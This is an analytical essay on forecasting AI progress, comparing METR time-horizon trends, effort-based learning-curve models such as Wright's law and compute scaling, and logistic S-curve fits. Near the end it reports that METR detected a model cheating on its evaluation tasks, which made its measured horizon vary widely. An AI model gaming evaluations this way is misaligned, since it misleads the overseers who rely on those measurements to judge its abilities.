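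Better tools could upset the balance in the other direction if the tools are AI models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. A shortage of computation for experiments could limit how much the extra labour adds to total effort. Davidson thinks that AI labour has already sped up research too much for the strongest version of that limit to hold, but that computation could still become a bottleneck later. If it doesn't, effort will grow faster as models improve, and the doubling time will shrink.

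The cancelling-effects argument therefore explains why a trend might stay straight while investment and research difficulty keep growing steadily, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. The past balance is a coincidence, and a forecaster who extends the line assumes that it will last.

### One break or a changing rate

The doubling time has roughly halved since the original study. AI may have followed one exponential until around 2024 and a steeper one since. Alternatively, the growth rate may keep changing, so that a single exponential approximates only a short stretch of the record.

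The argument for a single break is that developers changed how they train models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This training works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as those in METR's set. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics.

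*METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold before, while computation grew no faster than in the past. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, which at first took up only a small share of the computation used for training, so developers could expand it very quickly without raising total spending at the same speed. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, the faster rate is temporary, and the seven-month doubling time should return in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons permanently about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

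There is little sign of that slowdown so far, since a doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of about tenfold a year. But the rate has not clearly risen either. In January, METR's estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, shorter than the November figure. The difference may mean little because the two estimates use different tasks. A rate that stays near tenfold a year fits a single break better than continuous acceleration.

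*METR Time Horizons* notes that the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index also roughly doubled, but in early 2024, months before o1-preview. Either the estimated date is somewhat off or something other than reasoning models started the speed-up. A forecaster who chooses the date of a break after seeing the data can also make almost any noisy trend look like two straight lines.

Earlier estimates look more like gradual acceleration. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimates a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But the 2024 figure is more than twice METR's later estimate for all models since 2024. Each of these short periods contains only a few leading models, so one unusually good release or a revised set of tasks can change the estimated rate substantially.

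The strongest evidence against a constant rate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The earlier period already falls after the supposed break, so this would be a second speed-up within two years. METR attributes most of it to AI models doing AI research, a cause that could keep growing.

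The estimate is highly uncertain, however, ranging from 1.3 to three times the earlier rate, and it covers only one company. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR's horizons for public models show no comparable jump, though a trend line fitted to several years of data would respond slowly to a change that began only a year ago.

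A flaw in the scale could in principle produce some of the acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. The leading models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, so a small gain in ability could have produced a large gain in horizon. The flaw can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and the longest horizon reached a work week by November 2026. That is more than five doublings, or one about every four months.

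### Three years ahead

The next table projects the horizon forward three years from 40 hours in November 2026 at each of the rates above, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Horizon in November 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, models since 2019 | 207 days | 39 times | 9 working months |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 330 times | 7 working years |
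| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 1,000 times | 20 working years |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 5,100 times | 100 working years |

The longest forecast is about 130 times the shortest, even though all four assume exponential growth and start from the same horizon. Within METR's January data, moving the start date from 2023 to 2024 multiplies the forecast by 15. The usual confidence intervals don't cover this choice, because each one takes the start date as given. Even so, they are wide. For models since 2023, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time gives forecasts from two to 24 working years.

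The larger figures may not describe tasks in a meaningful way. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding a single bug, is hard to divide among several people, whereas a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If an AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks and manage the division of work, it might make progress on software projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. To the extent that it works, the practical difference between a horizon of seven years and one of 100 years would be small, and how soon AI can handle tasks of a few weeks would matter more. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 160 hours takes two doublings, or about six months at the fastest rate in the table and 14 months at the slowest.

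## The view that AI improves with the effort put into it

All four forecasts assume that the horizon keeps growing at a fixed rate whatever developers do. Under Wright's law, AI improves because developers put more effort into it, so the rate of progress depends on how fast that effort grows, and the date matters only because effort has risen over time.

### What counts as effort

Wright measured effort by the number of planes built. AI has no obvious equivalent. One candidate is the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) served to users. Others are money, researchers and computation.

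The inputs to AI development grow at very different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing explains most of the difference, since a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Staff numbers have grown much more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a figure of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI.

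The next table compares each of these with a time horizon that doubles every 207 days, as in METR's original study.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Doublings of the horizon per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 3.5 times | 1.0 |
| Training computation | 5 times | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6 times | 2.6 |

As Sahal's identity implies, all three rows describe the same progress equally well, but they lead to different forecasts. If spending stopped growing while chips kept improving by 49% a year, a model based on spending would predict that the horizon stops growing, while one based on computation would predict that it still doubles about every two years and three months.

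Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines several of these inputs. In the model, spending on chips and on hardware and software research determines the supply of effective compute, and effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. The model leaves out the availability and quality of training data. It also represents all algorithmic progress with a single number, although some improvements may help large models more than small ones.

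### Experience curves and scaling laws

An industrial experience curve for AI would plot the cost of producing a token against the total number of tokens served so far. It would show how engineers across the industry learn, over several years, to run models more cheaply as they run more of them. There seems to be no definitive public record of tokens served from which to draw this curve.

A scaling law relates a model's error or ability to its number of parameters, or to the computation or data used to train it. A developer could train all the models on the curve in the same month with the same methods. The developer moves along the curve by paying for a larger training run, regardless of how many models the industry has already trained. Most claims that AI follows an effort curve are about scaling laws, so the records for aircraft and solar panels are only loosely relevant to those claims.

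Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, emphasises what the two kinds of system have in common. The errors of neural networks fall as a power law over five to six orders of magnitude of resources, and he describes an engineer who plans a language model as using Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft", meaning tokens of training data. In his model, a learner meets one situation after another, and its level of learning is the probability that it has already mastered the next one. The failure rate falls exponentially with the number of trials if all situations are equally common, but as a power law if a few are common and many are rare. For example, if the frequency of a situation is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, each doubling of experience cuts the failure rate by about 29%.

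Novikov also finds that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so we can't tell from the shape how the learner works. Planes and language models both improve along a straight line on logarithmic axes, but this is therefore weak evidence that they improve for the same reason, or that the line for language models will continue as far as the one for planes.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

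Prices are the closest AI equivalent to the cost records behind Wright's law. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified. They estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

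The price fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. By comparison, the solar modules in the earlier sections became about 10% cheaper each year. The estimated fall in AI prices is least certain for SWE-bench Verified, where the 21 price points are consistent with no fall. When the researchers included models that were not among the best value, the price fell only about half as fast.

To separate better algorithms from other causes, the researchers looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can offer these models, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they attributed a threefold yearly improvement to algorithms. Most of the decline in price therefore came from research and engineering rather than cheaper chips.

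Earlier estimates vary much more. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Cottier and others, which found that the price per token fell between tenfold and a thousandfold a year, depending on the level of performance. The cost of running a whole benchmark depends as well on how many tokens a model uses, so a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. The study also covered an earlier period and fewer models.

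Prices fell fastest for the highest level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The researchers suggest that developers may have used different techniques for more capable models, such as training a small model to imitate a large one. Wright's law would also predict this pattern, because developers have sold little of a new ability, so its cumulative production doubles quickly.

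But the study measured prices against time, so it can't show whether experience caused them to fall. If the cumulative number of tokens served grew tenfold a year, a five- to tenfold yearly fall in price would imply a learning rate between 38% and 50%. If the number grew a hundredfold a year, the same fall would imply a learning rate between 21% and 29%. Prices also reflect profits and discounts, which can change without any technical improvement.

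Falling prices for old abilities also don't show how fast the best models improve. In the same data, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Developers used some of the savings to make models more capable.

### From computation to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues connect effort to ability directly. They start with two equations:

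Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt = k·A^(1-β)·E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training computation, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of research. E is the computation used for research experiments, and k, β and λ are positive constants. More experiments improve algorithms faster, but because β is positive, each further percentage improvement takes more experiments than the last.

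The first step is to turn the first equation into growth rates. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and C:

growth of Y = s·(growth of C + growth of A)

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computation rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same.

The second step is to find how fast algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by A gives:

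growth of A = k·E^λ / A^β

When E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithms improve at an increasing rate, until A^β catches up. When it grows more slowly, their improvement slows down. In the long run the two grow at the same rate, so:

growth of A = (λ/β)·growth of E

Because computation has been growing so quickly, getting halfway to this balance takes only a matter of months.

The third step assumes that training and experiments each take a constant share of R, the total computation used for research and development. C, E and R then all grow at the same rate, which gives:

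growth of Y = s·(1 + λ/β)·growth of R

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and total computation grew at roughly constant rates. If the equations are correct, s must therefore have been constant too, and F must be a power law. As long as s stays constant, the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of computation.

The paper puts s at 0.454 and uses 0.95 as an estimate of λ/β, so the factor s·(1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. If computation grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months. If that growth rate halved on a logarithmic scale, to twofold a year, the horizon would double about every 14 months.

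The most debatable assumption is that research depends on computation, not labour. If it holds, AI models can't speed up research on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers do about two thirds of the work of improving algorithms. In that version, if staff numbers kept growing at their past rate, halving the growth of computation would reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, if computation stopped growing, growth in staff alone would double the horizon only about every five years.

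The derivation can't prove that computation causes progress, because its first equation assumes that it does. Evidence for a causal link has to come from comparing models trained with different amounts of computation but the same algorithms.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are model families that come in several sizes. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods for every size, so differences in ability should mostly reflect computation. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with the same slope in both families.

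Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also used some direct measurements of the Llama models on METR's tasks, though these measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones. After they allowed for a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in their 30 data points (R² of 0.906).

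The points levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so its largest model had too little data for its size. The researchers replaced each model's actual computation with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949. A curve with gradually falling returns to computation fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

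This is better evidence for the effort view than two trends over time, because the release date hardly varies within a family. A slope of 0.454 means ten times as much training computation makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. But the test covers only training computation in two families. It provides no evidence for the second equation, in which experiments drive better algorithms and which accounts for about half of the predicted growth in the horizon.

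The paper also used the slope to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. Horizons grew faster than training computation alone can explain, and the remainder implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the contribution of algorithms is very uncertain.

### Forecasts if computation slows

To see what a slowdown would do, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research computation from 2018 to 2025 and used the company's spending forecasts to extend the estimates to 2030. In this projection, computation grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 continues at the rate of the final forecast year.

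A 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. The delays are longer for more demanding milestones because more of the growth required to reach them falls in the slow period. If returns to computation also diminish, as in the curve that fitted Llama and Qwen best, even a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

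These dates already look too late. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the horizon would reach a month around mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The mechanism could still be right, but a slowdown would then delay longer horizons instead.

The speed-up in time horizons since 2024 is a problem for the mechanism too, because Epoch AI reports that training computation has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020. Growth in Epoch's capability index also sped up, from six points a year for models without reasoning to 14 points a year for the best models since reasoning models appeared. If training computation tracks total research computation, the horizon now grows about twice as fast relative to computation as it used to.

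A temporary boost from reinforcement learning may explain this, but the supposedly constant factor would still have doubled within a few years. A forecaster would need to predict such changes as well as the supply of chips.

### Computation and researchers together

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give researchers a much larger role. They use a standard formula from economics:

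Y = A·K^α·L^(1-α)

In this formula, Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power in the United States, L is the number of people in relevant computing jobs, and A is a constant. The exponent α sets how much computing power contributes. Economic theory implies that, in a competitive market, 1 - α equals the share of an industry's income that goes to its workers. That share is about 80% in research and development organisations, so the researchers set α to 0.20 instead of choosing the value that fitted best.

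The formula explains why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. With an exponent of 0.20, computing power must double five times for output to double if the number of researchers stays the same.

The formula fitted patents best, with an R² of 0.93, followed by papers at 0.88. The fit was weaker for computer chess ratings (0.79), language modelling (0.71) and image classification (0.66). Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index from 8,858 combinations of AI tasks and datasets, which the formula fitted with an R² of 0.73. These performance measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the formula predicts.

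They suggest that AI's share of all computing power grew, although their calculation holds it constant. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The computation used to train leading models doubled about every six months over the same period. With α at 0.20, that growth in computation would double output every 2.5 years even without more researchers, a rate close to the growth of the index.

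The low exponent doesn't contradict the finding that horizons grow nearly as fast as computation, because the two studies measure different outputs. Doubling the number of papers is not the same amount of progress as doubling the time horizon. How much progress a given increase in effort produces therefore depends on the measures of both progress and effort.

A high R² is also unsurprising, because the inputs and outputs all rose fairly steadily. The main alternative that Douglas and Verstyuk consider, an output that doubles every two years along with computing power, is easy to beat. But their formula has the advantage that they fitted only the constant A and took α from payroll data.

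### Why effort and time are hard to separate

The economist William Nordhaus raised a statistical objection to learning curves in 2014. Experience may cut costs, but lower costs also attract buyers, which increases production. Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to experience. A regression of cost on cumulative production attributes all of these effects to experience.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer restate his argument as a formula. Suppose that cost falls at a rate a because of time alone, and that experience lowers it further with a true exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d for outside reasons, and each 1% fall in price raises it by a further e%. Once production grows exponentially, a regression that leaves out time gives the exponent:

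measured b = (a + b·d) / (d + a·e)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b is zero, and cost falls by 5% a year with time. If demand grows by 10% a year and e is 1, the measured exponent is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. The researcher would report a learning rate of 21%, although making more units did not reduce cost.

AI has a similar feedback loop. Better models bring in customers and investors, whose money pays for more computation, so some of the correlation between ability and computation could come from progress causing spending. This problem affects the trends over time but not the comparisons within Llama and Qwen, since revenue doesn't explain why a 70-billion-parameter model outperforms an eight-billion-parameter one from the same family.

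Adding a time trend to the regression helps only if production doesn't itself rise smoothly with time. American military production in the Second World War is an unusually good case because the government bought what the armed forces needed, largely regardless of price, and production rose steeply before levelling off or falling. Ford began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month that September, and cut output sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car still kept falling, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the rate of production.

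Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three wartime datasets and estimated the effects of experience and time together. The table below converts their coefficients into learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
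| Unit cost of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices for seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, and repeated this in the version published in 2022. "Time" here includes anything that would have happened without more experience of making the product, such as discoveries in other industries. If AI progress split the same way, halving the growth of effort would slow progress by about a quarter.

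The even split is only approximate. Learning rates differed widely between products, and the share due to time rises to as much as 70% under other plausible assumptions about factories' prewar experience. When the researchers let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimates became very imprecise. The factories mostly produced fixed designs, whereas AI developers constantly change theirs.

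Gains credited to experience can also come from other kinds of effort. The wartime paper cites a study of Liberty cargo ships by Thompson, who found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning. Shipyards became more productive mostly because they had more equipment. AI development resembles this more than it resembles practice on an assembly line, since AI developers also improve their product by adding machines.

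### Progress without production

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, found that some technologies improved significantly before anyone sold them. Cumulative commercial production was zero during this period, so it can't explain the improvement, and research is a likelier cause.

This is evidence against using production to measure effort, though not against the view that effort drives improvement. A study of chemicals by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen supports the same conclusion. Costs followed production experience most closely for products where the company had run specific research projects to improve manufacturing. High expected production made that research worthwhile, so production predicted falling costs partly because it encouraged research. For AI, this favours measuring research and computation over counting the tokens developers have served.

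But research effort doesn't produce progress at a constant rate. In their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that research productivity was falling in many fields. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing roughly exponentially because the industry kept increasing its research effort.

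Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in their equations through β. With λ/β at 0.95, experimental computation would have to grow about 3.7-fold a year to keep algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year.

However, the history of chips doesn't clearly show that effort predicts progress better than time does. In one informal comparison, which relied on an AI-generated plot, the industry's annual revenue and investment predicted progress up to 2010 rather poorly. Cumulative investment did notably better, and the calendar year did slightly better still. Each doubling of cumulative investment brought more progress later in the period than earlier, perhaps because faster computers helped engineers design better chips. A forecaster who fitted a fixed power law to the early decades would therefore have predicted too little progress.

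After 2010, cumulative investment would probably have given a better forecast than a calendar trend, because investment and progress slowed together. But lower investment may not have caused the slowdown. Companies may have invested less because progress had become harder, which is the same reverse causation as in Nordhaus's objection. The comparison is too rough to settle much, but it makes the success of calendar trends hard to dismiss as an accident of AI's short record.

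### What a slowdown in computation would reveal

If growth in computation slowed markedly, forecasters could compare the two views directly. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months and assumes that the growth rate of computation halves. The middle row uses the even split from the wartime data.

| Cause of progress | New doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
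|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Half time, half effort | 4.8 months | 230 hours | 1,300 hours |
| Effort only | 7.2 months | 130 hours | 400 hours |

After one year, the highest forecast is about three times the lowest. A single measurement could easily fail to show that gap, since METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. After two years the gap would be tenfold, and measurements of several models together should show it. The effect would also take time to appear, because developers need months to train and release models, and algorithmic progress would slow gradually as they ran fewer experiments.

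Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. AI progress sped up over the same period, but this isn't necessarily evidence against the effort view, because the chips also serve customers and training computation kept growing fivefold a year. Developers can protect research from the slowdown for a while by giving it a larger share of their chips or by training each model for longer.

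Training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of computing power indefinitely. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total supply will eventually grow at the same rate. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the share of the supply they need would then double each year, unless they also lasted longer. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the current trends to continue through 2030, so a clear test of this view may be several years away.

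What we could learn from a slowdown would depend on its cause. If investors cut spending because new models had disappointed them, computation and progress would slow together under either view. A shortage of electricity or chip-making capacity would be more informative, because it would limit computation however well the models were doing. A shortage that affected only some developers would be more informative still, because the others would show how fast the field was advancing without it. But if the affected developers copied their rivals' discoveries, they would fall behind by less than their loss of computation would suggest.

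## The view that AI progress follows S-curves

A shortage of computation is only one of the things that could end exponential growth in AI capabilities. On the S-curve view, every technology eventually meets some limit, so a steep rise so far doesn't guarantee that the rise will continue. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the logistic curve is exponential growth minus a quadratic term, with A for capability and K for the ceiling:

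dA/dt = k·A - k·A²/K

The second term can represent any obstacle that grows with capability, such as a dwindling supply of training data or money.

A field can keep advancing after one of its technologies levels off. Engineers replaced the relays in computers with vacuum tubes, the tubes with transistors, and separate transistors with integrated circuits, and computing kept getting cheaper throughout. A long exponential trend can therefore consist of successive S-curves, one for each technology.

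Suppose that each new AI technique eventually makes time horizons ten times longer and then yields no further gains, and that a new technique arrives every two years. Horizons then double about every seven months on average, as in METR's original study. If the techniques overlap enough, the trend looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. If researchers then fail to find another technique, growth stops once the gains from the latest one are exhausted, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier trend alone.

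### A logistic curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their 50% time horizons:

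h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. On their curve, the models released since o1-preview in September 2024 lie on the nearly straight middle part of the S.

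They call continued exponential growth plausible and don't claim to have shown that progress is levelling off. Their stated goal is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has the same stated goal, although its full title is bolder and asserts that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

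### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

In a second model, Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying base model:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

The base ability, b, comes from larger models and more or better training data. The reasoning ability, r, is zero for models not trained to reason. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful. Both b and r are logistic functions of the model's release date.

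This model was fitted to AI systems' individual successes and failures on METR's tasks. The base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

They argue that developers first improved AI by scaling up models and data, and that reasoning kept the trend going once this became too expensive. They date the end of the first phase to about 2023, but in their own fit, base ability was rising fastest in late 2024. A halt to scaling is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that training computation has kept growing fivefold a year since 2020. The date for reasoning is the less reliable of the two, because it falls more than six months after the release of the last model in the data.

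Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of any number of logistic curves that are equally steep and have evenly spaced inflections. At first every curve grows exponentially and their growth rates add up, so a product of three curves grows three times as fast as each one alone. Each curve more or less stops contributing once it passes its inflection, so the total growth rate drops from three times a single curve's initial rate to twice that rate, then to one times it, then towards zero. After the last inflection, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most two doublings remain.

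On a logarithmic axis, the theorem's curve bends downward from the first inflection onward, whereas METR's trend has bent upward since 2024. The fitted model can bend upward because reasoning adds nothing until developers introduce it, but in the theorem every technology contributes growth from the start. The theorem therefore describes how growth ends when no new technologies arrive, but not how a new one could speed it up.

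Any product of a fixed number of S-curves eventually plateaus, so the data a forecaster fits it to can affect only the date and height of the plateau. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is built into their model unless a significant breakthrough occurs.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated the mean squared difference between each model's predicted and measured horizon. They don't state the unit, but it is almost certainly minutes squared, because the horizons in the data were at most about three hours. The last column of the table shows the square root of this figure, which is a typical error.

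| Curve | What the fitting method optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | squared error in the horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | probability of the observed task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible curves made of polynomial pieces) | probability of the observed task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
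| Base and reasoning, both exponential | probability of the observed task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but it is also the only curve fitted to minimise the error reported in the table. The last row shows how large an effect this has. A model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve and its error of 340. It did far worse because the fitting method optimised a different measure. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason. They add that their models have more parameters than METR's and that they tested all the curves on the same data used to fit them.

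Whether an exponential or an S-curve fits better can depend on how error is measured. In one invented example, four AI models come out a year apart. The exponential grows fivefold a year, and the S-curve is logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes.

| | Measured horizon | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 minute | 1 | 0.6 |
| Year 2 | 5 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| Year 3 | 25 minutes | 25 | 25 |
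| Year 4 | 100 minutes | 125 | 100 |
| Total squared error, in minutes | | 625 | 1.2 |
| Total squared error, in doublings | | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Forecast for year 5 | | 625 minutes | 175 minutes |

Measured in minutes, the S-curve's squared error is about 500 times smaller than the exponential's, entirely because the exponential misses the last model's horizon by 25 minutes. Measured in doublings, which is the same as using logarithms, the exponential's squared error is seven times smaller, because the S-curve puts the first model's horizon too low by almost half. Using hours instead of minutes would divide both squared errors in the first comparison by 3,600, so the S-curve would still fit better.

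Logarithms are better for time horizons because measurement errors tend to be proportional to the horizon. An error of 20% changes GPT-2's two-second horizon by less than half a second and a two-hour horizon by 24 minutes. Squared error in minutes therefore gives nearly all the weight to the last few models and almost none to the first four years of data. However, logarithms give GPT-2 as much influence as GPT-5, even though GPT-2's horizon comes from tasks lasting a few seconds, whose length may be a poor measure of how hard they are for an AI.

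### Data from before a slowdown

METR rejects the logistic curve because it sees no sign that growth in time horizons has slowed. It also warns that early data can't determine the curve's ceiling, and a simple calculation supports this. A logistic curve is below the exponential it initially follows by y/K, its current height divided by its ceiling. When the horizon is two hours, a curve with a ceiling of 20 hours is 10% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 200 hours is 1% below. Switching to a new set of tasks changed METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a gap of 10% would be impossible to see.

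This is a good argument against trusting any fitted ceiling, including the one from June 2025. But it also means the data couldn't rule out a ceiling of 20 hours, which is close to what Ge and colleagues set out to show.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion through a fairer comparison than their error table. It used the same statistical method to fit four curves to METR's task results: an exponential, two that can rise faster, and one that levels off. All four predicted left-out data nearly equally well. The exponential reached a one-month horizon around September 2028, while the curve that levels off almost never did.

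A METR researcher replied that the analysis had left out data going back to 2019, and that an exponential or a slightly faster curve would probably fit the whole period best. The post's author then added the older data and still found little difference between the scores, although no smooth curve fit the visible kink in 2024 well. A chain of S-curves would produce such a kink when a new technique took over, but other changes in the growth rate could also produce one.

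The levelling curve in this analysis is an S-curve in ability, which rises with the logarithm of the horizon, so the ceiling can be far more than twice the horizon at the inflection. If such a curve started from GPT-2's two seconds and had its inflection at 110 minutes, about the level of the best models in mid-2025, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3,300 before the inflection and by the same factor after it. The ceiling would be about 6,000 hours, or three working years.

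### Testing the ceiling

The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted directly to horizons makes a much stricter prediction, because its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates from around that date: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Doubling these gives a ceiling of about three to four and a half hours.

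METR had already measured a model above that range when the paper came out. In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, but the paper's list of models ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three to four times the ceiling. Even the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

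The comparison is inexact because the estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from METR's revised tasks. GPT-5's horizon on those tasks is about three and a half hours, which would put the ceiling at seven hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is still well above that, but the bottom of its interval is not, so Opus 4.6 alone doesn't settle the question.

Later measurements leave much less doubt that models have passed the ceiling of about seven hours, although some are hard to interpret. R&D World reported that METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but all are above the ceiling. By November 2026, the leading models had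 a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's much longer tasks, nearly six times the ceiling.

Errors in the human times are unlikely to close that gap. ErnestScribbler estimated a systematic error of up to 2.3 times. If it affected all tasks equally, it would shift the ceiling by the same factor. If it affected only the long tasks, the November horizon would still be about 17 hours. These measurements refute a single logistic curve with its inflection in mid-2025.

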